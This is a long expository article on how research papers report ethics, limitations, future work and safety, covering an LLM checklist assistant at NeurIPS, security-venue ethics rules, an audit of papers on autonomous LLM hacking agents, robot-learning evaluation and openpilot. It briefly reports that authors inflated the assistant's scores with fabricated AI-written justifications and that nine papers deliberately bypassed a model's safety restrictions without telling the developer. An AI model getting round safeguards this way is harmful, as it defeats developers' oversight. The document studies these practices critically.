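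Authors may also answer Yes for fear that a No will count against them. Under ACL Rolling Review's guidance, as in the NeurIPS template, a No is not grounds for rejection. But Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), whom Jinnath and Zhao cite, analysed 10,405 submissions that used an earlier form and found that those with more Yes answers had higher acceptance rates. This does not show that reviewers punish a No, because better papers may have more to report.

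### A language model as checklist assistant

Software might be able to compare each checklist answer with the paper when reviewers have no time to do so. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tried this at NeurIPS 2024 and reported it in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. Authors could upload a draft before the deadline, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, checked each of the 15 answers on that year's checklist separately. For each answer, the model was given the question, the official guidelines, the author's answer and justification, and the text of the paper. It returned comments and a score of 1 for no issues, 0.5 for minor improvements or 0 for critical problems.

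The organisers kept the assistant separate from the review process, and reviewers never saw its comments. Authors voluntarily submitted 234 papers. A survey afterwards received 78 responses. More than 70% of respondents called the assistant useful, more than 70% said they would revise their paper or checklist, and 35 described specific changes they planned to make.

Goldberg and colleagues compared the checklist justifications for 40 papers that were submitted twice, and the ones in the second submission tended to be significantly longer. The trial had no comparison group, however, and some authors would have expanded their answers before the deadline anyway. Longer justifications also do not show that anyone ran another test or added a safeguard.

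Of the 52 people who described problems, 20 complained of inaccurate feedback and 14 said the assistant was too strict. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so the complaints about accuracy may no longer apply.

The assistant was also easy to game. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors could significantly raise their scores by having an AI system rewrite their justifications, including with fabricated content, without improving the paper. A stronger model would probably notice more justifications that conflict with the text, but it still could not verify claims about anything outside the paper, such as whether the authors screen people who request their model. Only authors saw the scores in this study, so they gained nothing by cheating, but they would have a reason to cheat if a conference used the scores to decide which papers to accept.

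### Security conferences that can reject papers

Security researchers routinely publish work that attackers could use, and their conferences have stricter rules. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, compared the 2026 requirements of six leading venues. All six reserve the right to reject a paper that does not comply, but they differ in what they ask for:

| Venue | Separate ethics section | Weighing of benefit and harm | Steps to reduce harm | Discussion of misuse |
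|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No rule |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

"Conditional" covers rules that apply only to some papers and rules that are recommendations. AsiaCCS's ethics rule is too short to specify any of these items.

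USENIX Security requires the most. Authors must analyze whom their work affects, as Davis and colleagues tried to do for their own work. They must also weigh the harms, explain why they decided to proceed, and either describe how they reduced each risk or list the risks that remain. Readers can see from that list which safety work is still undone, but the list does not assign the work to anyone. Neither the NeurIPS checklist nor the ICML sentence requires such a list.

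Happe and Cito then examined whether authors who recognise misuse also do something about it. They collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each presenting a system in which a language model attacks computers to test their security, with little or no human direction. Someone who obtains such a system could use it to attack computers without their owners' consent. One researcher coded the ethics reporting in every paper, two language models coded it again, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

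Misuse came up in 57% of the papers, but only 15% reported a concrete step against it. Happe and Cito counted three kinds of step as concrete: reporting a flaw to those who could fix it, restricting access to the system for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Including general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, raises the share to a third. Among the 31 papers that recognised misuse, 77% reported no concrete step, and 48% offered neither a concrete step nor general advice.

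About 52% of the papers that mentioned misuse offered defenders at least general advice, compared with 9% of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The shares offering concrete steps were 23% and 4%, but with so few papers this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The same authors took much more care over their own experiments. In 91% of the papers, they described at least one measure to keep the system from causing damage during the study, such as running it in an isolated environment. These measures protect the laboratory and its immediate surroundings but have no effect once someone else runs the code. In 39% of the papers, the authors released the code publicly. Only 7% said they had withheld it or restricted access for security reasons.

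The audit covers only what authors reported, so it may miss precautions they took without mentioning them. For example, 43% of the papers did not say whether their code was available, and some of those authors may have withheld it deliberately. Happe and Cito also made a very generous count, in which they treated this silence and any general advice as safeguards. They assumed, too, that authors who protected their laboratory had recognised the potential for misuse. Even on that count, 96% of the papers recognised that potential and 70% had a safeguard.

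The gap resembles the one Liu and colleagues found in the 2021 NeurIPS statements. It is more striking in security research, because attack systems have an obvious harmful use.

Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit cannot show whether the threat of rejection works. Happe and Cito are sceptical, because authors could meet most of the requirements by naming the people affected and describing the possible harm. They want conferences to ask which concrete steps prevent the harm and what harm the authors accept. They also propose that authors who bypass a model's safety restrictions report this to its developer. In nine of the papers, the authors did so intentionally, and none mentioned telling the developer.

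## Whether later papers carry out the future work that papers name

A future-work statement names something that somebody could do after publication, so researchers can look for it in later papers. *Automatic Recognition and Classification of Future Work Sentences from Academic Articles* (2022) made an early attempt at this by comparing keywords in these statements with the abstracts of later papers. A match suggests that a topic was still popular, but not that anyone did the proposed work.

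*Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues, 2026) collected 72,070 future-work statements from 23,113 natural language processing papers published between 1979 and 2025, and used a language model to judge whether later papers had taken them up.

### From a sentence to a follow-up paper

The papers come from the conferences ACL, EMNLP and NAACL and the journal TACL. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, read the conclusion and future-work sections of each paper, or the last few hundred words if the software found no such sections. It extracted sentences that named specific work still to do, under instructions to discard general remarks such as "Future work is needed".

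This procedure leaves out many scope statements. For example, Kim and colleagues set aside formal certification in a sentence that doesn't announce a plan or suggest one to anyone else, so a search like this would probably miss that sentence.

The team then looked for later papers in two ways. They first took every paper in the collection that cited the original. Because a group may do the proposed work without citing the paper that proposed it, they also compared each statement, together with its paper's abstract, with the abstracts of all later papers. Each later paper received a score:

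$$s = 0.7 \times s_{\text{semantic}} + 0.3 \times s_{\text{BM25}}$$

Here $s_{\text{semantic}}$ measures similarity of meaning, as estimated by a model trained on scientific papers, and $s_{\text{BM25}}$ measures how many distinctive words the texts share. The team kept up to five papers that scored at least 0.45. They found no candidate for 16.3% of the statements and counted these as having no follow-up.

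Boriceanu and colleagues used Gemini to compare each remaining statement with the candidate paper's abstract. The model checked first whether the two papers worked on the same kind of problem, and then whether the later paper did what the statement named. Its output was "yes", "partial" or "no". They counted a statement as addressed if it received at least one "yes" or "partial".

### Applications fare better than repairs

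By this measure, 36,017 statements had follow-up, or 50.0%. The median delay was two years, and 78.8% of the follow-ups came within five. The rate depended on what the authors had proposed:

| What the statement proposed | Statements | With follow-up | Rate | No follow-up detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the work in an application | 4,096 | 2,694 | 65.8% | 1,402 |
| Extending the method, data or task | 21,800 | 11,727 | 53.8% | 10,073 |
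| Starting a new direction | 10,643 | 5,712 | 53.7% | 4,931 |
| Fixing a limitation | 35,529 | 15,884 | 44.7% | 19,645 |

Repairs were the most common kind of proposal and the least likely to have follow-up. More than half of the limitations that authors proposed to repair (19,645 of 35,529) had no detected follow-up. Boriceanu and colleagues do not separate limitations that affect safety from other limitations, so we can't tell from their results how many of the 19,645 were safety-critical.

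Boriceanu and colleagues suggest that an application gives later researchers a concrete task, whereas a limitation may be technically hard or too small to make an attractive paper. The method may also contribute to the gap, because Gemini was given only the abstracts of later papers, and an abstract might not mention an old weakness that the paper fixes along the way.

Follow-up rates may also depend on the age of the statements. Because ACL and EMNLP now require limitations sections, proposed repairs may come disproportionately from recent papers, which researchers have had little time to follow up. Boriceanu and colleagues warn that their rates for 2024 and 2025 are lower bounds, but they do not compare the four categories within the same publication year.

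The team also used software to group most of the statements into 14 themes. Defence against adversarial attacks, meaning inputs crafted to make a model fail, had the lowest follow-up rate, at 37.3%. About 1,500 of its 2,413 statements had no follow-up. This is consistent with the idea that researchers neglect protective work, but a theme about making software more efficient had almost as low a rate, at 37.8%. The attack theme is also a loose grouping. One of its two published examples calls for tests "under stronger adversarial settings", and the other for a study of offensive content in a dataset.

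When a statement did have follow-up, the later paper was usually by other people. In 93.1% of cases the later paper and the original shared no author, in 5.3% they shared at least one, and in the rest the names were ambiguous. False matches probably inflate the first figure, because an unrelated paper returned by the search will nearly always be by other people. But even if a quarter of the matches were false and all of those were by other people, only about 7% of the genuine follow-ups would share an author with the original.

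### How far to trust the 50%

These results depend on the label "partial", which Gemini's instructions reserved for papers on the same topic where "the specific work is not actually done". Boriceanu and colleagues still count it as follow-up, reasoning that it shows some continuation, but they do not report how many of the 36,017 cases rest on it. Under this rule, the invented paper that left "operation alongside people" to future work could count as followed up once somebody trained a similar arm to pass parts to a simulated person.

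Two people who had not worked on the paper checked Gemini's judgments by each labelling the same 200 statements as addressed or not. The sample contained 50 that Gemini had counted as addressed with high confidence, 50 with lower confidence, 50 that it had rejected, and 50 borderline rejections where the later paper looked very similar.

The two annotators often disagreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.38. Its formula is

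$$\kappa = \frac{\Pr(a) - \Pr(e)}{1 - \Pr(e)}$$

where $\Pr(a)$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $\Pr(e)$ is the share on which they would agree by guessing at their usual rates. One annotator labelled 37% of the statements as addressed and the other about 52%, so guessing would give agreement of about 50%. A kappa of 0.38 then corresponds to actual agreement of about 69%, because $(0.69 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.38$. The conventional scale calls this "fair". McHugh, in a guide to the statistic for medical researchers, considers that scale too lenient and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate.

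Most of the disagreement was in the borderline group, where the stricter annotator accepted none of the 50 statements and the other accepted 23. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, so agreement might be better on ordinary ones. Even so, two careful readers can disagree about whether a later paper did what an earlier one proposed.

The stricter annotator accepted 73% of the statements that Gemini had counted as addressed. Boriceanu and colleagues multiply the 50.0% by this share to get a conservative estimate of about 37%. If the same correction applied to limitations, the number without follow-up would rise from 19,645 to about 23,900. However, the correction only removes statements that Gemini wrongly counted as addressed. According to the more generous annotator's labels, Gemini also missed many follow-ups, so the true rate could be higher than 50%.

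The published counts also appear to include false credit. Boriceanu and colleagues list the eight researchers whose papers addressed the most statements by other people, with between 1,031 and 1,206 each. One of them had only eight papers in the collection. The same eight people wrote *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,315 difficult questions for testing language models. Most likely, the software credited this one paper with roughly 1,000 follow-ups, but a set of test questions cannot have carried out 1,000 different proposals. Removing those follow-ups would lower the total by less than 3%, but other papers may also have received undue credit.

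The delays also look oddly distributed. Only 2.9% of follow-ups took between six and ten years, but 18.3% took longer than ten. Boriceanu and colleagues think some of the longest delays may come from wrong publication dates. Such errors affect the median much less than the mean of 4.85 years.

The search could not detect some other follow-ups. The counts by venue show that every follow-up it found appeared in ACL, EMNLP, NAACL or TACL, so it would not have counted a clinical trial in a medical journal or a repair that a company made to a product without publishing it. The search found no follow-up in those four venues for the 19,645 limitations, but somebody may have fixed some of them elsewhere.

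### Following proposals by hand

*How the Future Works at SOUPS* (Suray, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024), a much smaller study, found a far lower figure. It examined all 27 papers from the 2019 edition of SOUPS, a conference on how people use security and privacy tools, and found 129 future-work statements in 26 of them. It then checked 978 later publications that cited the papers. Only eight statements, or 6%, had been followed with at most minor differences in a later publication whose authors showed that they knew of the suggestion.

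In one successful case, a usability study of two-factor login methods called for research on a broader population. A later team pointed out that earlier samples had been small or made up of students, and recruited smartphone users aged 26 to 82. Far more often, Suray and colleagues found papers on a similar theme with no sign that the researchers had acted on the suggestion.

In 121 of the 129 statements, the authors named no one more specific than the research community to do the work. In the other eight, they said they would do it themselves, but none of those eight statements met the test. About a quarter of all 129 statements were so broad or ambiguous that they gave neither an objective nor a method.

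A single researcher did most of the reading, and the study could not find work by people who never cited the original paper. It also covers a different field, so the 6% does not correct the 50%. The two figures differ largely because Suray and colleagues counted only proposals that visibly prompted the later work, whereas Boriceanu and colleagues counted any later research that came close enough to the proposal. For safety, the looser definition has the advantage of including proper field tests by people who never read the proposal, since those tests still protect people. Its drawback is that it also includes research that merely comes close to a field test, which protects nobody.

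### From a later paper to actual use

The 65.8% rate for applications is a rate of further papers, not of deployments. A later paper that applies a method to medical records, for example, counts as an application even if the method was only run on a stored dataset.

Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) looked instead at whether papers report any use. Their survey, *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, covers research on agentic AI (systems that plan, coordinate or act towards a goal) for purposes such as disaster response and public health. They searched four academic databases with terms based on the United Nations' development goals and kept 112 papers from 2015 to 2026. Of these, 28 reported a deployment or a test. Only five of the 28 were field deployments with real users at work, and the other 23 were small-scale tests, a category that includes studies with recruited participants.

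Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, labelled every paper from its title and abstract. One of the researchers then labelled 50 papers without seeing the models' answers, and the team used the researcher's labels for those papers and a model's label for the rest. On deployment, the researcher agreed with GPT-4o on 70% of the 50 papers (kappa 0.48). The team had picked many of these papers because the models disagreed about them, so agreement over the whole set was probably higher. The labelling would have missed any trial described only in the body of a paper.

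Nemkova and colleagues then tested whether some groups of papers were more likely than others to report use. They excluded four papers with mixed deployment status, leaving 108. One more paper is missing from the comparison by system type.

| Group | Papers | Deployed or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Published before 2023 | 32 | 9 (28%) |
| Published from 2023 onwards | 76 | 19 (25%) |
| Systems built on language models | 54 | 14 (26%) |
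| Older kinds of agent | 46 | 10 (22%) |
| Teams of people and AI | 7 | 3 (43%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Nemkova and colleagues conclude that the lack of deployment is a "field-wide condition", but the data are too weak to support that. The newer papers reported use 3 percentage points less often than the older ones, with a 95% interval from about 22 points less often to 15 points more often, which is compatible with a large decrease, a large increase or no change. The comparison of system types is also weak because one group has only seven papers.

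Statisticians have long warned against this inference. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had shown that it needed 1,800. The trialists declared the treatments equally effective, but their results were consistent with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. The survey of agentic AI has a similar sample size, about 100 papers.

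The overall share of about a quarter is more reliable, and reviews of two narrower subjects are consistent with it. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on heating, ventilation and air conditioning and found four pilot studies and no system in routine operation. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (Eicher and da Silva, 2026) reviewed 421 studies of software that analyses students' comments on teaching. Researchers demonstrated an output for users such as teachers in 258 of them, but had the intended users evaluate it, or went further, in only 49.

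These reviews record how far each project had got by publication. Someone may have deployed the other systems later, and a company that did so would have little reason to write a paper about it. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found deployed systems by asking the people who build them, through 20 interview case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners whose systems were already deployed. In 68% of cases the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. So some developers do add human checks before or during use, but a search of research papers alone would rarely find them.

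## Robot learning papers: success rates, transfer and missing safety reports

Robot learning researchers do some of the work of transfer themselves. Many of their papers are about moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot, or from one robot to another. These papers usually report the result as a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completed its task. This figure does not show how much adjustment came before the trials, how often somebody stepped in, or what the robot did when it failed.

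### From a simulator to a real robot

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) catalogue many differences between simulators and reality, including play in the joints, delays in the motors, and batteries that deliver less power when they are old or under load. They warn that a policy can do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, and that such a policy can endanger people near the real robot.

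They also define a performance gap for a policy $\pi$:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

Here $J$ is the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Researchers try to make this gap small, which doesn't require a perfect simulator. But the reward covers only what its designers put into it. If it counts the parts lifted and ignores how hard the arm presses, the gap can be zero while the real arm presses much harder than the simulated one.

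Domain randomisation is one of the most popular ways to prepare a policy for reality. Researchers vary the simulator's textures, lighting, masses, friction and delays during training, hoping that the real world will fall within the range. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works on transfer, describes an early success from 2017, in which a detector trained only on randomised synthetic images located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A year later, a team working with a four-legged robot found that randomising the physics was not enough, and had to model the motors better first.

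Researchers can also fit the simulator to the real robot. They record how the robot moves, then adjust the simulated friction, masses and delays until the simulation matches. If the simulator makes a wrong assumption, for example that a soft object is rigid, tuning these values will not fix it, and researchers may train a second model to correct the simulator's predictions. One team replaced the simulated motors of ANYmal, another four-legged robot, with a learned model. Policies trained in the improved simulator then worked on the real robot without further training, and could get it up after a fall.

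A third approach lets the policy adapt while it runs. The policy uses the robot's recent movements to estimate how heavy a load is or how slippery the floor is, and adjusts within a fraction of a second.

Contact and soft materials remain difficult. In one cloth-handling study that He and Xu describe, a policy trained in simulation succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest real-world task, but only about 40% at diagonal folding and 47% at hanging.

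Aljalbout and colleagues end their recipe for transfer with a loop in which researchers test the policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator and train again. A published success rate may come from the last of several rounds. Unless the paper reports the earlier rounds, readers can't tell how many failures the team saw or whether any were dangerous.

Laboratories commonly protect real robots with virtual walls, software limits that the arm may not cross. They rarely simulate these walls and almost never simulate the controlled stop that many robots make when communication fails. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy may therefore fail to react properly to a safety mechanism that was absent from its training.

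Simulated people are also crude. They usually follow preset movements with a few basic reactions, and a policy could exploit that predictability. The group in the invented paper could have put a simulated person at the next bench instead of leaving people to future work, but a good result would have been weak evidence of how the robot would behave when a real colleague reaches into the tray at the wrong moment.

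### From one robot to another

In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) examine the work that remains when a policy is moved to a robot with a different body. They focus on foundation models, which are large models trained on varied data and meant for reuse across robots and tasks.

Suppose the invented group wants to run its policy on an arm from another manufacturer. It first has to calibrate the new arm, which includes working out where the camera sits relative to the arm and how often to send commands. Then it has to align the policy with the arm's controller, the software that turns commands into motion, because the same command, such as "move the hand slightly forward", can produce a different speed or distance on each arm.

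Even a correctly aligned motion can go wrong on contact. A gripper with a different shape or surface may let the part slip or squeeze it too hard. If the new arm is shorter, a recorded movement may be out of its reach or cause a collision. The group also has to make sure the arm stops safely after a failure and can then try again or wait for help.

A new robot usually needs its own training data. OpenVLA, an openly available model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, needed 10 to 150 demonstrations per task on a Franka arm. He and Xu conclude that pooling data from many robots reduces this work but does not eliminate it.

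Domae and colleagues note that system integrators do much of this work in industry, while researchers, engineers and students do it in laboratories. A laboratory can therefore achieve a high success rate partly through the skill of people who know the robot well, and a buyer of the same arm would not have those people.

### An empty category and missing counts

To see where work remains, Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems or groups of related methods. Three researchers coded each one independently, first by what it shares between robots, such as plans or movements, and then by the main work left to do on the new robot. After they had settled their disagreements, the second set of categories looked like this:

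| Main work remaining on the new robot | Method groups |
|---|---|
| Connecting plans to skills that the robot has | 2 |
| Calibration and controller alignment | 12 |
| Contact and force | 7 |
| Safety and recovery | 0 |

Domae and colleagues conclude from the zero that safe stopping and recovery have not yet become a central research target for robot foundation models, not that these problems are solved.

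However, the coding scheme made it hard for a group to qualify for that last category. Each group could have only one main category, and the researchers used the last one only when stopping, recovery or a similar problem was a central unresolved part of the method. A method that still needed calibration would usually go under calibration, even if nobody had worked out how the robot should stop.

The coders also agreed poorly about the remaining work. All three chose the same category for only 10 of the 21 groups, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.33, compared with 0.78 for what the methods share. Most disagreements were about whether alignment or contact was the main problem, so the low kappa gives more reason to doubt how the groups were split between those two categories than to doubt that another category was empty.

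Domae and colleagues also searched the main papers and public supplements of nine method groups for information about the work on the new robot. For seven of the nine, they could not identify counts of safety events, interventions and recoveries. For three, they could not find enough detail about setup or calibration. They chose the nine as examples, so the result does not give a rate for the field. Some teams may also have kept careful records without publishing them.

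As a remedy, Domae and colleagues propose a report card with 11 items. They filled it in for OpenVLA as an example, and these four items cover most of the work that a success rate leaves out:

| Item | What authors would report | What was public for OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the new robot | Demonstrations, adaptation trials, recovery data | 10 to 150 demonstrations per task |
| Calibration and setup | Cameras, coordinate frames, gripper, control rate | Control rate in part, no calibration details |
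| Work on the real robot | Adaptation trials, resets, robot time, reruns | Evaluation trials only |
| Safety, intervention and recovery | Stops, unsafe contact, interventions, recoveries | Examples of recovery, no counts of stops or interventions |

The card also separates trials used to improve the system from trials used to measure it. Domae and colleagues suggest plotting performance against the amount of adaptation, such as the number of demonstrations or human interventions. The plot would distinguish a method that reaches 90% after five demonstrations from one that needs 400.

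A team that had kept a log could fill in the card with little effort. Doing so would not oblige anyone to make the robot safer, because a team could report twelve emergency stops and still publish. But an integrator who read that number would know where to start the safety work.

### How well authors support their transfer claims

He and Xu instead examined how well papers support the claim that transfer helped. They took one claim from each of 185 papers and graded the experiment behind it. In 145 cases (78.4%), the experiment compared two conditions that differed only in what was transferred, such as a policy with and without randomised training, and used the same amount of data from the target robot for both.

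Only 15 of the 185 (8.1%) also reported dispersion, meaning the number of trials or training runs and a measure of how much the results varied. The share was similar for claims about transfer from simulation to reality (3 of 43) and lower for claims about transfer between robots (1 of 31). He and Xu point out that some authors may have repeated their experiments without reporting the variation.

They found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims in their collection. They counted a replication only if a group with no author in common reran the same comparison under closely similar conditions, so trying the method on a new task did not count.

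He and Xu stress that these percentages describe a curated collection. They chose works that illustrate particular mechanisms, and the coded papers go only up to July 2026, so the percentages do not estimate practices across the whole field, and replications may exist outside the collection. One person did the primary coding and gave unclear cases the lower grade.

Still, the lack of replication matters because later comparisons have changed conclusions before. Early papers reported that robots learned better if their vision software was first trained on large collections of images or video. Later studies found that a carefully tuned policy trained from scratch matched or beat the pretrained versions on most benchmarks. A factory that chose its software based on the early papers might have paid for a benefit it could have got for less.

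He and Xu's grades concern whether transfer caused the improvement. An experiment could earn the top grade without measuring a single contact force.

### What 50 trials can show

Suppose the invented group runs 50 new trials on its real arm and 45 succeed. The success rate is 90%, but 50 trials leave a lot of uncertainty. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, gives the formula for the Wilson interval, which is suited to small samples. With $\hat{p} = 0.9$, $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it becomes

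$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.938 \pm 0.092}{1.077}$$

The true success rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

Suppose nobody was hurt. If the injury rate per run is $r$, the chance of 50 runs without an injury is $(1-r)^{50}$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about 5.8%, so the trials rule out only injury rates above roughly 6%. The group would need about 3,000 injury-free runs to bring that limit down to one in 1,000.

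The group's log might also show that a student stepped in during 10 of the 45 successful trials. Seven times the student nudged a part into place, and three times they paused the arm because it was swinging towards somebody. If the arm would otherwise have failed in all ten, it succeeded on its own in only 35 trials, or 70%. The following table shows what these results would allow over 1,000 runs:

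| Event | In 50 trials | 95% range for the rate | Expected in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, with the student helping | 5 | 4% to 21% | 40 to 210 |
| Failure, without help | 15 | 19% to 44% | 190 to 440 |
| Pause to protect somebody | 3 | 2% to 16% | 20 to 160 |
| Injury | 0 | up to 6% (one-sided) | up to 60 |

A paper that reported only "90% success" would be compatible with every row. Given the three pauses, the lack of injuries may also have depended on the student, so a workshop that installed the arm without someone at the stop button could not rely on getting the same result.

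All these ranges assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use. *Physical AI* points out that trials may be correlated if they share a setup, an operator or a continuous session, which would make the real uncertainty larger. If a table took the person's place in all 50 trials, as in the invented paper, the zero is not evidence about injuries to a person at that bench.

Published tests are often smaller than this. *RoboLab* (2026), which runs each policy ten times per task in simulation, notes that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 19 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 90%. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, gives a similar number for physical trials, but adds that the number of objects matters more than the number of trials for claims about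 unfamiliar objects.

Comparing two policies takes even more data. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 trials of each policy, according to the calculation in *Physical AI*. Few university groups could run that many trials on a real arm, where somebody has to put the parts back after each attempt.

A robot learning group could more reasonably be expected to demonstrate safety by counting events that can lead to an injury, such as emergency stops and contacts above a force limit, than by counting injuries. These events happen more often, so the group would need fewer trials to estimate their rate, and it could use the results in a risk assessment.

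### Why success in transfer is not evidence of safety

In their survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) state that "nominal task success and safe execution are not equivalent". A robot can finish its task after an unstable grasp, excessive force or a near miss, and a success rate still counts this as a good result. If a robot fails safely, by noticing the danger and stopping before it does harm, the success rate counts this as a bad result.

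Transfer makes this worse because it can change how a robot fails without changing how often. Suppose the invented arm fails in 10% of runs both in the simulator and on the bench. In the simulator, it drops the part back into the tray. On the bench, a delay in the motors makes it overshoot and carry the part into the space where the person stands. The success rate is the same, but any safety conclusion drawn from the simulator is wrong.

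Kim, Park and colleagues do not accept robustness alone as evidence of safety. Showing that a policy still works under different lighting supports a claim about its ability. The result is evidence of safety only if the test is tied to a hazard, for example by counting collisions.

Safety during use is an active research subject, despite the empty category in Domae and colleagues' table. The survey covers methods that detect a failure as it develops, block an unsafe movement, limit contact force or help the robot recover. But Kim, Park and colleagues warn that evidence from monitoring and contact is often specific to one robot and its sensors. Someone who moves a policy to a new arm has to repeat those tests, and the researchers who developed the policy and the monitor have not necessarily taken on that job.

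Safety tests for robots often assess only the plan, so a robot can pass one and still crush an object it picks up. Kim, Park and colleagues list 24 representative benchmarks and evaluation frameworks, 16 of which concern safety. They classify seven of those 16 as supporting claims only about plans, such as whether the software refuses a dangerous instruction.

One of the measures they describe, the intervention rate, would make human help visible. Researchers calculate the share of each trial's time taken up by interventions, such as stops or requests for help, and average these shares over all trials. Because the rate measures time, it can make short emergencies look trivial. If the student in the example paused the arm for one second in each of three 100-second trials, the pauses would add only 0.06 percentage points to the rate over all 50 trials. Authors would also need to report the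 number of interventions and the reasons for them.

### The limitations section at CoRL

Authors could report all this in the limitations section that the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) already requires. Under the 2025 call for papers, every submission should include a section describing limiting assumptions, failure modes and other weaknesses, "and how these might be addressed in the future", which invites a statement about future work.

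In 2025 CoRL stopped counting this section towards the eight-page limit, so authors could describe failures at length without cutting their results. CoRL counts it again for 2026, although accepted papers get a ninth page for responding to reviewers. Authors who run out of space can move details to an appendix, but reviewers don't have to read it.

CoRL tells its 2026 reviewers to check that the limitations section "honestly discusses assumptions and failure modes", and calls a frank one "a sign of a careful paper, not a weakness". This gives authors some protection if they admit, for example, that a student had to pause the robot arm. For methods meant for physical robots, CoRL considers tests on real hardware the strongest evidence and credible transfer from simulation the next best.

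The rule does not mention safety events or human interventions, and authors can satisfy it with a paragraph about slow training or a small set of objects. Reviewers who notice that nobody tested the emergency stop can give the paper a lower score, but CoRL tells them not to request new experiments when authors reply to the reviews. People who download only the code may never see the section, and some open robotics code already runs in cars on public roads.

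Nobody appears to have published a study on whether CoRL's rule changed what authors report. The closest evidence comes from language processing, where Thaeprasit and colleagues could not separate the effect of a mandatory section from other causes. CoRL changed its policy twice, so researchers could run a better test by measuring what share of accepted papers in 2024, 2025 and 2026 report the number of stops and interventions. If the share rose in 2025 and fell in 2026, lack of space would be a likely reason for the missing counts. If it stayed low throughout, more space alone would probably not fix the problem, and CoRL would have a reason to ask for the counts explicitly.

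## Open autopilot code in cars and weapons: openpilot and ArduPilot

Robotics code can reach the public without a paper, and therefore without a limitations section. openpilot is driver-assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes ordinary cars. ArduPilot is an autopilot for drones, boats and other unmanned vehicles. Both are free to download. openpilot's maintainers describe it as research software, but people commute with it. Armed forces put ArduPilot in attack drones, even though its developers have pledged not to support weapons.

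### From a cancelled product to free code

In 2016 the startup comma.ai, founded by the hacker George Hotz, planned to sell the comma one, a kit that would add lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control to certain Honda and Acura cars. On 27 October the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent the company a letter and ordered it to supply information. Fortune (2016) reported that NHTSA warned it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective.

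The order contained 15 questions, including how owners would install the device, when it would ship and what evidence supported its safety. The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016) reports that comma had until 10 November to reply or face a fine of $21,000 a day. *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016), from the same publication, quotes NHTSA urging comma to delay sales "unless and until you can ensure it is safe", though the agency did not ban the product.

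Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day, complaining on Twitter about "dealing with regulators and lawyers", according to Engadget's *Geohot cancels his self-driving add-on amid legal scrutiny* (2016). Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016) objected that much of the letter would apply equally to Tesla and other carmakers. Jalopnik's *The Feds Were Right To Question The Safety* considered the questions reasonable for a company about to put its device in people's cars. Robohub's objection is a better argument for questioning Tesla too than for leaving comma alone.

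On 30 November comma published the openpilot code and plans for the hardware on GitHub. Fortune (2016) suggested the next day that this had probably sped up the company's larger plan. Publication also let people build the device themselves, with no manufacturer to answer NHTSA's questions about it.

### What the research-only notice does

openpilot's README has long described the code as "alpha quality software for research purposes only" and "not a product". It makes users responsible for obeying local laws, disclaims any warranty, and asks them to indemnify comma, which means covering its costs if their use of the software leads to a claim.

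The research notice probably places few legal limits on users. Comma releases most of the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it for any purpose. The notice describes the software's purpose but does not clearly withdraw that permission, so driving to work with openpilot is unlikely to breach the licence.

The indemnity could matter more, although a court might not enforce it against somebody who installed the software without reading the README. Even a valid indemnity would only settle whether comma or the user ultimately pays. A person injured in another car hasn't agreed to it and could still sue comma. The notice doesn't bind NHTSA either, and the agency is now investigating openpilot.

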